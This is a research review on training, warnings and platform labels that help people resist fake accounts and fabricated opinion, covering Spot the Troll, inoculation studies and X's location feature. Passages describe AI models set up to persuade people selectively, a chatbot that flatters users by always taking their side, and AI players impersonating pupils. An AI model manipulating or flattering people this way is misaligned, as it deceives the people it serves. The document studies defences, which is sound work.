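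## Training people to recognise fake accounts

Most training against online manipulation teaches people to judge claims and headlines, not the accounts that spread them. Abed, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games*, reviewed 54 games about misinformation and found only three that covered bots. Two of these, Harmony Square and Escape Fake, show how bots create traffic and a false consensus. The third, Spot the Troll, is the only one whose main task is recognising fake accounts. The review calls this bot detection, but people ran the fake accounts in the original quiz, so it mainly teaches players to recognise troll accounts.

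A good test of such training would take place weeks after the lesson and use accounts that participants hadn't already seen. It would also include many more real accounts than fake ones, because that is the mix people encounter on most of the internet.

### How the Spot the Troll quiz works

The Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina released the quiz in 2020, and people have opened it more than a million times. It is free and shows eight social media profiles, one at a time. For each profile:

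1. The user looks at the picture and description and scrolls through several posts.
2. The user decides whether the account is real or a troll.
3. The quiz gives the right answer.
4. A further page points out the details that give the account away, or that suggest a real person, with tips for judging other accounts.

Everyone who takes the quiz sees the same explanations, whether or not they guessed correctly. In the original version, all the fake profiles came from Russia's Internet Research Agency and appeared alongside real users' profiles.

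The quiz teaches people to look for extreme language, posts about hoax events, and pictures of attractive young people, often women. Other signs are a lack of personal information, an interest only in famous people and national news, and a claim to represent a group with no identifiable members. An infographic in Clemson University's *Troll Spotting* similarly has readers check whether the account is anonymous and whether it has any personal posts.

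Many real people use pseudonyms or post only about politics, so some of these signs will also apply to them. Darren Linvill, one of the quiz's creators, told the Charleston City Paper that he did not care about people's scores but wanted them to think about whom they engage with and retweet.

### What happened when researchers tested it

*The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy* (Lees, Banas and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the quiz on 2,847 Americans in April and May 2022. About two-thirds came from a sample that matched the US population on characteristics such as age and party, and the rest were people aged 60 or over. Three of the five researchers, including Linvill, belonged to the Media Forensics Hub, so they were testing their own quiz. But the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, which makes it easier for others to check the results.

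The researchers randomly assigned participants to take the quiz or to play the video game Snake, for at least seven minutes. Everyone then judged eight Twitter accounts that had not appeared in the quiz, each with its profile and six tweets. Twitter had traced four of them to the Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan government and banned them. The other four belonged to real users who had agreed to take part. Half of each group leaned liberal and half conservative. Participants could answer "troll", "real" or "not sure", and the researchers counted "not sure" as wrong.

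Quiz takers got 4.25 of the eight accounts right on average, compared with 3.82 in the Snake group. Guessing by coin toss would average 4, though a person who was sensibly unsure about a few accounts would score lower. The quiz takers did better only on the fake accounts.

| Average result | Snake group | Quiz group |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts recognised (of 4) | 1.97 | 2.62 |
| Real accounts recognised (of 4) | 1.85 | 1.61 |
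| Discernment (fake accounts recognised minus real accounts called fake) | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Discernment rose among quiz takers, who caught more fakes than they would have if the quiz had only made them suspicious of everything. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the difference in discernment was clearly larger than chance would produce.

Discernment rose more among Republicans (from 0.22 to 0.52) and independents (from 0.29 to 0.70) than among Democrats, who started at 0.76 and reached 0.82. The quiz may be most helpful to people who are worst at the task, but the researchers caution that their study had little power to detect differences between parties. Older people recognised fewer accounts correctly than younger people but gained about as much from the quiz.

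Before judging the eight accounts, participants rated their ability to recognise inauthentic accounts from 1 to 7. The average was 3.91 after the quiz and 4.50 after playing Snake. The quiz's creators wanted to reduce overconfidence, so they counted this as a success. However, quiz takers later estimated that they had got 4.42 accounts right, compared with 3.99 in the Snake group. Both groups overestimated their scores by 0.17, so quiz takers were no better at judging how well they had done.

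The researchers had also hoped to reduce hostility between the parties by showing that trolls pose as both liberals and conservatives, but the quiz had no detectable effect on that hostility. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated their own party 51.5 points above the other after the quiz and 50.6 points above it after playing Snake. Quiz takers found false headlines slightly less reliable but didn't lose trust in true ones, so their greater suspicion of real accounts doesn't seem to have spread to real news.

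### How often a trained user's suspicion would be right

Half of the accounts in the test were fake, but the Media Forensics Hub itself tells people that the vast majority of social media accounts are genuine. It also tells them that real people can post obsessively or repeat state propaganda. Judging how useful the quiz would be in an ordinary forum therefore requires knowing how often people mistake genuine accounts for fake ones.

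Lees and colleagues don't give this rate directly, and it isn't simply the share of real accounts that people failed to recognise, because some of those answers were "not sure". But it follows from the discernment scores:

real accounts called fake = fake accounts recognised − discernment

The Snake group averaged 1.97 hits out of 4 (about 49 percent), and the quiz group averaged 2.62 (65.5 percent). Subtracting 0.47 for the Snake group and 0.67 for the quiz group leaves 1.50 (37.5 percent) and 1.95 (about 49 percent).

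The quiz increased the share of real accounts that people mistook for trolls by about 11 percentage points. Correct recognition of real accounts fell by only 6 points. The rest of the increase came from people who would otherwise have been unsure, as "not sure" answers about real accounts fell from about 16 to 11 percent. The quiz therefore made people more willing to call a real person a troll, even though it also made them less confident in their ability.

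Suppose people judged 1,000 accounts at these rates, and 50 of the accounts were fake. Lees and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their averages imply these results:

| Among 1,000 accounts, 50 of them fake | Without the quiz | After the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts caught | 25 | 33 |
| Real accounts called fake | 356 | 463 |
| Chance that an account called fake is fake | 6.5% | 6.6% |
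| Chance that any other account is fake | 4.1% | 3.4% |

The quiz would help users catch eight more fake accounts, but they would also accuse about 107 more real people. When they called an account fake, they would be right almost exactly as often as before, and only a little more often than the 5 percent they would get by picking accounts at random. Quiz takers became better at telling fake accounts from real ones, but this mostly led them to accuse more accounts rather than to accuse more accurately.

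A rough calculation with the bell-curve model behind d′, the measure of sensitivity, can separate greater suspicion from greater skill. If the quiz had only made people more suspicious, a false-alarm rate of 49 percent would have come with a hit rate of about 61 percent. The actual hit rate was 65.5 percent, so about 11 points of the 16-point rise in fakes caught came from suspicion and 5 from skill. On this model, d′ rose from about 0.30 to 0.43, a real gain, but people were still poor at the task.

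These figures illustrate the problem with rare fakes but are not a precise forecast. People may be less suspicious in a quiet forum than in a test they know contains trolls. The test also had only four real accounts, so one or two odd-looking ones could have raised the false-alarm rate considerably. In Kats and Sharif's experiment with bots, people wrongly accused 23 percent of the other accounts, a far smaller share than in this test.

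Trained users would have to mistake far fewer real accounts for fake ones before training could justify accusations. If 5 percent of accounts are fake and trained users spot 65.5 percent of them, they could wrongly accuse no more than about 3.4 percent of real accounts for at least half their accusations to be right.

When only 6.6 percent of suspected accounts are fake, acting on a suspicion is worthwhile only if the benefit of being right about a fake is at least 14 times the harm of being wrong about a real person. Not sharing a stranger's post may meet that test, but publicly calling the stranger a troll almost certainly doesn't. The quiz is therefore better suited to Linvill's aim of making people think before they retweet than to teaching them to expose trolls.

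### What quiz takers did on Twitter

Lees and colleagues also checked whether behaviour changed outside the laboratory. They collected nearly 246,000 tweets from 505 Twitter users who had posted their quiz scores between 15 September and 30 October 2020. They compared each person's tweets from up to three weeks before the score appeared with those from up to three weeks after, allowing for how active the whole group was on each date.

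People retweeted 0.97 fewer posts a day after sharing their quiz scores, a fall of about 26 percent from the average of 3.71. Original tweets fell by about 14 percent, but that could have been chance. The fall in retweets lasted for the rest of the study period, so it is the best evidence that the quiz has any effect beyond the day people take it.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because these users chose to take the quiz. Someone who takes a quiz about trolls and posts the result may already have decided to be more careful. These users were also unusually active on the day they posted their scores, so a later drop in activity might only have been the end of a busy spell. The researchers found no sign that activity was already falling beforehand, which makes that explanation less likely.

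People can also share less without becoming more selective. If they retweeted a quarter less of everything, a campaign would reach fewer people but still make up the same share of what others see. To test whether users had become more selective, the researchers looked at retweets of accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by July 2022, because their owners had deleted them or Twitter had suspended them. They found no significant change.

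That result is inconclusive, partly because users had retweeted such accounts only about once a week on average. The estimated change was a fall of about 12 percent, but the data were compatible with anything from a 40 percent fall to a 16 percent rise. The quiz could have reduced these retweets as much as the others, or not at all. Missing accounts also aren't necessarily fake, since real people close their accounts too.

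### The updated quiz and other training

Clemson University's *Media Forensics Hub launches updated "Spot the Troll" quiz* describes a second version, which still has eight profiles but covers propaganda from other states, financial fraud, health scams and people who falsely claim military honours, as well as Russian trolls. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that both the original quiz and their test used accounts from around the time of the 2016 election, and that trolls' tactics change. The update should help with this weakness.

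In the announcement, Patrick Warren, the hub's co-director, calls Spot the Troll the only tool with evidence that it makes people better at recognising fake accounts. But the evidence comes from the original quiz, so it can't show whether the new examples work as well. The signs the quiz teaches may also have become easier to hide. It tells people to look for missing personal details, but the Chinese team whose internal reports OpenAI exposed planned to give its characters everyday lives and lifestyle posts, which would supply those details.

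Training other than Spot the Troll has also worked. Kenny and colleagues asked people to judge whether 60 Twitter personas were humans or bots. In one experiment, some participants saw a score that estimated how bot-like each persona was, while others saw only a warning about bots. In another, some watched a video that taught rules of thumb for recognising bots. The scores improved people's judgements, the video improved them somewhat less, and the warning had no effect.

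People were also rarely willing to share posts from a persona they had called a bot, even posts they agreed with. Calling an account a bot therefore seems to change what people do, which makes false alarms more harmful to real users. As in the researchers' earlier study, the answers counted as correct came from detection programs, so the results show only that the video made people agree more with software. This may also have given the scores an advantage.

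### Training against accounts run by AI

Two recent projects have given students practice with accounts that language models run, and neither shows convincingly that they learned to recognise them.

#### Finding impostors in a group chat

Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) created DoppelBot, a game for middle school pupils, described in *Detecting AI Impostors*. Three pupils sit in the same room but communicate only by typing, under code names. Three AI players join the chat, each posing as one of them. Before the game, pupils enter personal details such as a hobby and a favourite animal. The software uses these details to draft replies, then rewrites the replies to copy the way the pupil types. After each 100-second chat, players vote, and anyone who receives a majority is removed. The pupils win if they remove every AI player.

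The researchers tested the game on two days of a summer camp. On the second day, they also gave the software information about the pupils' slang and favourite topics, which made its messages more like theirs. Even so, the share of votes that correctly went to AI players rose from 79.3 to 86.7 percent. When two researchers later judged the full transcripts, they were about 92 percent accurate for both days, which suggests that the second day's AI players weren't simply easier to spot.

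The pupils' improvement could be chance, however (p = 0.10). A more detailed analysis of 215 votes found a significant improvement on the second day, though it shrank in later rounds. The study also had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning to recognise AI and how much from learning the game.

The high scores are less impressive than they look. In the first round, a player could vote for any of three AI players or two humans, so even a random vote had a 60 percent chance of being right. Pupils could easily recognise the impostor posing as them. They also voted as a group, so some may have followed others without noticing anything themselves.

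The biggest change was in how the pupils tried to catch the impostors. Irrelevant messages fell from 38 to 9 percent of the chat, and messages that exploited something the AI couldn't know rose from 3 to 15 percent. One pupil asked what colour the wall was, and also found that the AI would say there were six people in the chat when only three were human.

These are good questions for people who share a room, and similar ones could expose someone impersonating a colleague. They are less useful against a stranger in a comment thread, who could be anywhere and has no reason to know about the wall. Schumacher and colleagues tested pupils against AI players with new details on another day of the camp, so there was at least a short delay. But half of the players were AI, so we can't tell from the game how often pupils would accuse real people in an ordinary chat.

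#### Building bots to understand them

In the second project, students ran the bots themselves. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which 108 teams from 18 Australian universities tried to influence a fictional presidential election. Each team could run up to 40 AI-driven accounts on a private social network, where another 4,000 AI characters acted as voters. The teams' bots wrote more than seven million posts, about 60 percent of the site's content.

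The students did not become more confident that they could spot bots. The researchers had expected the competition to protect them, and took this result as a sign that it had not. But confidence is a poor measure of skill. Users of Spot the Troll, for example, became less confident and more accurate. The competition did not test detection, so nobody knows whether the students improved.

There was little reason to expect students to get better at recognising bots. Nearly every account on the site was a program, and each team ran only one by hand, so students had almost no chance to compare bots with real people. The scoring rewarded volume, and some teams abandoned subtle influence for spam. Vassar and colleagues acknowledge that students learned to manipulate others without any training in detecting manipulation. They plan to add a stage in which teams find and counter one another's bots.

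The competition may have had an unwanted effect. Students tended to agree beforehand that spreading misinformation would make them feel guilty or ashamed, but afterwards they were neutral or disagreed. Only 83 students answered the second survey, compared with 256 for the first, and there was no control group. It is also reasonable to feel less guilty about lying to fictional voters. Still, anyone planning to teach people about campaigns by having them run one should check whether it makes manipulation seem more acceptable.

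### Why feedback matters

People rarely find out whether an account they suspected was fake. Participants in the five-day experiment with adaptive bots got no such feedback either, and they did not improve with practice. La Gatta and colleagues found that participants who liked and followed bots more often were better at detecting them, and suggested that they had learned how bots behave by interacting with them. But if experience alone taught people to detect bots, the group would probably have improved over the five days.

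Feedback seems to help people tell AI-generated text from human writing. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to say which of two texts an AI had written. Those who were told immediately whether they were right answered correctly 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for those who weren't. Several people in the second group were wrong almost every time, probably because they had settled on a mistaken rule and nothing corrected them.

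An advantage of asking people which of two texts a human wrote is that general suspicion can't improve their score, because they have to pick one even if they distrust both. A teaching exercise that shows a real and a fake account side by side might have the same advantage, though accounts on social media don't come in such pairs.

### Training people without making them suspect everyone

Training people to recognise AI-made faces has run into the same difficulty as Spot the Troll. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports an experiment with 184 people, in which those given a short lesson did 2.79 percentage points better than the control group. The trained group improved on fake faces but got worse at recognising real ones. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, describe the results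 of earlier training programmes as mixed.

However, training doesn't have to increase false alarms. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports an experiment in which 32 intelligence analysts judged whether images were real, before and after a 30-minute lesson from an expert. Their overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 percent, and the share of real images they recognised rose by 14.2 points. The result may not carry over to ordinary users judging accounts rather than images.

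Lees and colleagues tested people's skill only immediately after the quiz, so their study does not show whether any such improvement lasts. The nearest evidence is about judging news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged headlines with images and discussed them with an AI system. The AI's help improved their judgements at once but did not lastingly improve their ability to judge news by themselves. Because they had help from a chatbot rather than a lesson with explanations, this result is only a reason to check whether the effects of account training fade.

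A school or newsroom that runs its own training can avoid some of these problems. The examples should include many real accounts that look suspicious, such as those of anonymous users, people who post all day and people with extreme opinions, and explain what suggests they are real. Trainers should also say that most accounts people meet are genuine. The experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that a lesson in which half the accounts are fake may teach people to expect fakes everywhere.

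"Not sure" should count as a good answer when a profile and six posts don't provide enough evidence. Tests would be more informative if they asked participants what they would do next, such as scroll past, look for outside evidence, report the account or accuse its owner, and marked down accusations that the evidence doesn't support.

To find out whether the training worked, the organisers could randomly choose half the group to take it a month later than the rest. Just before the second half takes it, both halves would judge the same new accounts, perhaps 5 fake and 95 real, and the organisers would compare the results. They should report the fakes caught and the real accounts accused separately, because someone who called all 100 accounts real would be 95 percent accurate while catching no fakes.

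## Warning people before they meet fabricated opinion

Training reaches only the people who take it, and they must still judge each account themselves. Another approach is to warn readers shortly before they encounter a campaign, in the hope that its comments will influence them less even if they can't tell which accounts are fake. Most research on these warnings draws on inoculation theory, which the social psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s.

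### How inoculation works

McGuire compared persuasion to infection. Just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus, an inoculation message exposes a person to a weakened argument. The message first warns people that somebody will try to change their minds, then gives an example of the argument they will meet and refutes it. McGuire assumed that most people have little practice in defending their beliefs and little motivation to defend them, as Boman (2021) explains in *Examining characteristics of prebunking strategies to overcome PR disinformation attacks*. The warning is supposed to motivate them, and the refutation is supposed to give them practice. Inoculation is also called prebunking, a word Twitter used in 2020 when it warned users of false claims about postal voting before the US election.

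A defender can refute a particular claim, such as a story that a president has bought a yacht, or explain a technique, such as quoting fake experts. Refuting a claim gives people an answer to that claim but won't help with the next one. Explaining a technique could help with stories nobody has invented yet, but people have to recognise the technique themselves, and honest people use some of the same techniques.

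Faking a majority is one version of a common technique, the appeal to what other people think or do. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, found this appeal in about a fifth of 214,646 fact-checked claims.

### Three warnings against forged comments

An experiment by Zerback and colleagues with 2,353 people showed that forged pro-Russian comments can change political opinions. The researchers also tested whether inoculation prevents this. According to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, they created mock Facebook previews of news stories from a reliable outlet about the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, the 2016 US election and the use of toxic gas in Syria. Under each preview were two comments that doubted Russian involvement or, in the Syrian case, the Syrian government's.

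The researchers compared three kinds of warning. The table shows how each might be worded for a reader about to see a comment claiming that Russia had nothing to gain from poisoning Skripal. The wording is illustrative, not the researchers' own.

| Kind of warning | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat only | A warning without a refutation | "Some comments on this story may be fakes meant to change your mind." |
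| Refutational-different | A warning and a refutation of some other argument | "Some will claim that Britain never named any suspects. British police named two in September 2018." |
| Refutational-same | A warning and a refutation of the argument the reader will meet | "Some will claim that Russia had nothing to gain. Attacking a former agent warns others not to change sides." |

Only the refutational-same warning, which rebutted the specific arguments people would later read, worked, and its effect had disappeared two weeks later. Even after a warning, the fabricated comments could still change people's opinions and make them less certain. The University of Passau reports the same result for the companion study on perceived public opinion.

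The only effective warning is also the hardest to provide, because a defender has to know what the forged comments will argue, write a refutation and get it to readers first. If the protection disappears within two weeks, covering a twelve-week election campaign would take at least six rounds of warnings. An operator with a language model can produce a new argument in seconds, and a defender can't refute a specific false story, such as one about a president's yacht, before someone invents it.

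Zerback and colleagues therefore recommend continuous efforts, not a single campaign, and messages about specific issues, not abstract ones. This is most realistic when a campaign repeats itself. EU vs Disinfo notes that pro-Kremlin outlets use the "who benefits?" argument almost every time someone catches Russian operatives, so a defender could keep a reply ready. Newsrooms can also often predict the comments under today's story from those under yesterday's, and could put a short refutation directly above the comment field.

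Warning a whole population is harder to justify. In the Twitter studies described earlier, about 1 percent of people accounted for most of the exposure to covert campaigns, so a mass warning would introduce a campaign's arguments to many people who would otherwise never have seen them.

#### Do warnings have to be so specific?

Other research gives more support to general warnings. Boman cites a 2010 meta-analysis of 41 inoculation studies that found no difference between refuting the argument people later met and refuting a different one. Because it dates from 2010, the meta-analysis provides little evidence about forged social media comments, but it covers far more evidence than one experiment. Zerback and colleagues' result may therefore be specific to their materials, or to comments that seem to come from ordinary people.

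Explaining who is behind a campaign may also help. In an online study of 965 people, Boman tested warnings that described astroturfing and what its organisers stood to gain. Including these details in a message that let readers make up their own minds helped protect an organisation's reputation against an astroturfing attack. *Protecting Against Disinformation* (Boman, 2023) found in an experiment with 534 people that inoculating the public worked better than not responding. These studies measured people's attitudes to the organisation and what they intended to do, not what they thought the majority believed.

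The strongest recent evidence for a general warning comes from a study of chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with an AI model set up to change their views. Some first read a short warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the warning, people moved about 8 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, and the warning cut this movement by roughly half. In one of the two experiments, also telling people which side the AI would take gave no significant extra protection.

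That warning had advantages that a warning about comments would lack. Participants knew which speaker it referred to, they talked to the AI right after the warning, and the researchers measured their views as soon as the conversation ended. A reader who learns that some comments in a thread may be fake doesn't know which ones to ignore.

General warnings about chatbots don't reliably work either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* describes a 2026 experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. Labels warning that the chatbot was flattering them changed their view of it but not its influence on them. An AI that agrees with people may be harder to resist than one that argues against them. If that also applies to comments, warnings will help least with readers who already sympathise with a campaign.

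### Games and videos, and how quickly they wear off

Most recent inoculation research teaches people common misinformation techniques, because one game or video can then serve millions of people. In the game Bad News, players learn six of these techniques by spreading absurd misinformation on a simulated social network. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pooled 40 studies with 85,373 participants and found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations in the short term. People's stated willingness to share it fell by 0.23 standard deviations.

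*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people that tested how long such effects last. The first experiment used a text refuting the claim that scientists disagree about human-caused climate change, and the second used Bad News. The table gives the difference from a control group in standard deviations.

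| Time since inoculation | Text | Bad News game |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 8 or 9 days | 0.38 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| 29 days | 0.28 | Not significant |

The text's effect had halved after about a week but was still detectable after a month. When people read the text again after eight days, the effect at 29 days was 0.48, although the gain over a single reading could have been chance. The second reading improved people's memory of the text but not their motivation to resist misinformation, and memory was the best predictor of how long the protection lasted. This suggests that a short message people see repeatedly may be more useful than a long one they see once.

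Videos can also work for a month, according to the same research. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) reported longer-lasting effects from a field study on Instagram in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. They advertised a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34, then asked users one question about a made-up headline. Of those who had watched the video, 59.6 percent recognised the manipulation, compared with 38.2 percent of a control group. Five months later, the difference was still 22 points.

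The study probably overestimates the video's effect. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow full random assignment, and the treatment group included only people who had watched at least half the video. To get 403 answers from each group, the researchers had to approach 188,137 people in the control group but only 45,285 in the treatment group. Viewers were therefore about four times as likely to answer, which suggests that they were already more interested in the subject. The question also had only two possible answers, and the control group scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

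A randomised field study on YouTube is better evidence, though its effect was smaller. Van der Linden and colleagues report that people who had seen short video ads about manipulation techniques were about 5 to 10 percent better at recognising those techniques within the next 24 hours.

Recognising a technique is also easier than judging whether a claim is true. Guo and colleagues taught some of the 749 Americans in their study which persuasion strategies misinformation uses and reminded them that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. Participants then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider among people who had the lesson than among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. For claims on unfamiliar subjects, the gap was 0.42 points wider, which was statistically significant.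 This result is hopeful because forged comments may also have more influence on unfamiliar subjects, but the study didn't include comments.

### What people do after a warning

A warning could limit a campaign's reach if it made people share less of its material, since ordinary users relay most of what covert accounts write. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested this in two preregistered studies on Twitter, now X, in 2021 and 2022. They listed 967,640 users who followed accounts that had posted at least one tweet flagged as misinformation, then paid Twitter to show some of them a 30-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation and others a video about how children learn.

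The researchers found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the first study, about 0.47 percent of tweets with links in both groups led to unreliable sites. But for privacy reasons, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30 percent of the people on the list and filled the remaining places with similar users. About a quarter of the people Twitter targeted were counted as having seen a video. So at most 7.5 percent of the people whose tweets the researchers analysed had seen one, and nobody knows which ones.

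If the inoculation video had cut the sharing of unreliable links by 10 percent among those who saw it, the group's total of about 39,000 such links would have fallen by only about 300. The researchers could not have detected a drop that small, so they rightly do not conclude that the video had no effect. They also found significant effects in opposite directions when they analysed different periods, such as 6 or 24 hours around the start of the campaign, so a single significant result from a noisy field study is weak evidence.

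They give good reasons to expect small effects anyway. Many people share misleading posts out of habit or political loyalty, and a video about manipulation is unlikely to stop them. The video can affect what the rest share only if they watch it and then, before its effect fades, come across something misleading that they would otherwise have shared. Earlier research found that this video's effect faded within 48 hours, much sooner than the month Maertens and colleagues reported for videos.

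*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates what would happen if every Twitter user saw such a video. It applies the effect measured on YouTube to a model of Twitter and finds a modest drop of 1.6 retweets per user. The simulation assumes that the protection lasts a full month and that people share less in proportion to how much less susceptible they become. Both assumptions increase the estimated effect, so the real one could well be smaller.

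Inoculation may help people more when they choose what to read. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues gave half of 3,007 Americans a text about fake experts that used the tobacco industry as its example. Participants then chose which of four headlines on a subject they would click.

| Chose a headline with a reliable expert | Control group | After inoculation |
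|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 63.6% | 73.4% |
| Safety of genetically modified food | 57.3% | 61.3% |

These are choices stated in a survey, not actual visits to websites. Participants also read a misleading article, which made their beliefs about its subject less accurate whether or not they had read the inoculation. The loss of accuracy was about 40 percent smaller in the inoculated group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment can't show whether inoculation reduced the loss. Avoiding a false claim seems easier than resisting one after reading it, but readers of comment threads can't choose to see only the genuine comments.

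### Whether warnings lower trust in true information

Warnings can make people doubt things that are true. In a Dartmouth College experiment by Chun and colleagues, inoculation reduced trust in only one of four reliable headlines, an accurate report that 90 Nobel laureates had vouched for genetically modified food. The researchers suspect that people took the laureates for another group of fake experts.

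Other measures have done more damage. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these measures reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not significant. A week later, all the effects in the United States had disappeared.

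Researchers disagree about whether inoculation has the same drawback. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a 2023 reanalysis by Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham, who found that inoculation made people more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. Two of their co-authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, have helped develop and test inoculation measures, but the analysis rests on a large body of data.

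Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers design their tests. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, notes that general scepticism can appear because a study contains more false items than true ones. But Guo and colleagues used 13 false claims and 7 true ones, and their lesson did not reduce belief in the true claims. The reminder that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false may have helped, although participants who had the lesson without the reminder didn't lose trust either.

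The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that people already tend to doubt true news, so some loss of trust would matter more than it seems. A warning about forged comments could do similar harm if it made readers dismiss sincere commenters. The studies of news and claims don't measure that harm, but it is worth looking for because the Spot the Troll quiz made people more likely to mistake real users for trolls.

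People also have to accept the warning. Participants in *Inoculation hesitancy* thought they were better than average at detecting misinformation, and they were reluctant to accept inoculation from sources they didn't trust. A government that warns voters that its critics are fake will probably persuade mainly its own supporters, and others have good reason to suspect its motives.

### Correcting the perceived majority with real figures

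A general warning also doesn't tell readers which side the fake accounts are on. In the earlier street closure example, four fake accounts turned a real majority of six to four into a minority of six to eight. If a warning made readers trust every comment half as much, they would still see six comments against eight, or 43 percent support, and would only be less sure of that estimate. To correct it, they would need to know that all four fakes were on the same side, and which side that was. If they guessed the side from their own politics, they could easily make the estimate worse.

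A defender could instead tell readers how many comments were fake and which side they took, or publish a poll. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried either approach and then asked people what they thought the majority believed. The closest test is still the companion study by Zerback and Töpfl, which measured perceived public opinion after the three kinds of warning. But a refutational warning rebuts the comments' claims about an issue, not the impression that many people agree with them.

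The closest evidence on giving people real figures comes from a study of agreement among scientists. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, showed people news articles that gave climate contrarians and mainstream scientists equal weight. Some participants first learned how many scientists actually agree, and some read an explanation of the misleading technique. Learning the real level of agreement clearly raised participants' estimates of it, while the explanation had no detectable overall effect on those estimates.

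In their inoculation text, Maertens and colleagues also defended a true figure for agreement among scientists. A misleading petition lowered people's average estimate of that agreement from 84 to 80 percent. When people read the text before the petition, their average estimate rose from 85 to 92 percent.

These results suggest that a real figure can protect people from a false impression of what others think, at least for a while. But agreement among climate scientists is very high and changes slowly, whereas public opinion on a new issue may be closely divided. Polls may disagree, and most local disputes have no polls. A poll may also show that the campaign's side really is in the majority. Defenders who published only the polls that suited them would soon lose readers' trust.

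Telling readers afterwards that some comments were fake may not be enough. Van der Linden and colleagues note that people often go on relying on misinformation even after they have accepted a correction, and a false impression of what the majority thinks could persist in the same way. A newsroom with a suitable poll could test this cheaply. It could randomly assign readers to see the same thread with no note, with a note saying how many of the comments were fake and on which side, or with the poll result. It would then ask them what share of the public supports the plan and whether they would be willing to comment, and repeat the first question two weeks later.

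## Labels and account information shown by platforms

Platforms can show people facts while they are reading, including some that only the company has, so people don't need to remember a lesson or have seen a warning. Platforms have used five main kinds of labels and account information.

| What readers see | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A note that software runs the account | A box that bot owners can tick on the social network Mastodon | Bots whose owners don't tick it |
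| A note that a government controls the outlet | Facebook's "state-controlled media" label, introduced in June 2020 | Accounts that hide their link to a government |
| A note that AI made the content | Meta's "AI Info" tag | Unmarked AI content, and anything a person wrote |
| A notice that the user met a fake network | Twitter's notices to 1.4 million Americans after the 2016 election | Networks nobody has found |
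| The account's country and history | X's "About this account" | Domestic campaigns, and operators who disguise their location |

Notices sent to people who encountered a fake network are well targeted, but platforms can send them only after finding the network, which can take months. Like other corrections, a late notice probably undoes only part of the damage. This is a guess, because the experiments below tested other kinds of label.

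### What X's location feature revealed

X began rolling out "About this account" on 21 November 2025. Anyone who clicks the joining date on a profile can see where the account is based and whether it has changed its username. According to an explanation from X quoted by Social Media Today, the platform infers the location from the account's IP addresses, so an operator can't simply type in a false country. According to Hackread's *How To Hide Your Location on X (Twitter) by Switching to Region*, Instagram had shown similar details for years, while Facebook gave locations for pages but not for personal accounts.

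Within days, users found that accounts with names like @TRUMP_ARMY— and @MAGANationX belonged to people in South Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe. The accounts had verified badges, as AP's *X's New Feature Raises Questions About Foreign Origins of U.S. Political Accounts* (2025) noted, so the badges had given readers no useful information about who ran them. The monitoring firm NewsGuard identified several supposedly American accounts that were leading spreaders of misleading claims, Fortune (2025) reported, including the claim that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a 2024 presidential debate.

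An account's foreign location doesn't show that a government is involved. The Axios article *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) pointed out that the owners of these accounts may have wanted the revenue that X shares with popular accounts.

The locations can also be wrong. Three NBC journalists found that X placed them in countries they had recently visited, according to Michigan Public (2025). A rumour that the US Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel was false, because X never showed locations for official government accounts. Users can replace their country with a wider region, such as "Africa", and a virtual private network (VPN) can make them appear to be somewhere else. X warns readers when it suspects a VPN, but people also use VPNs for legitimate reasons.

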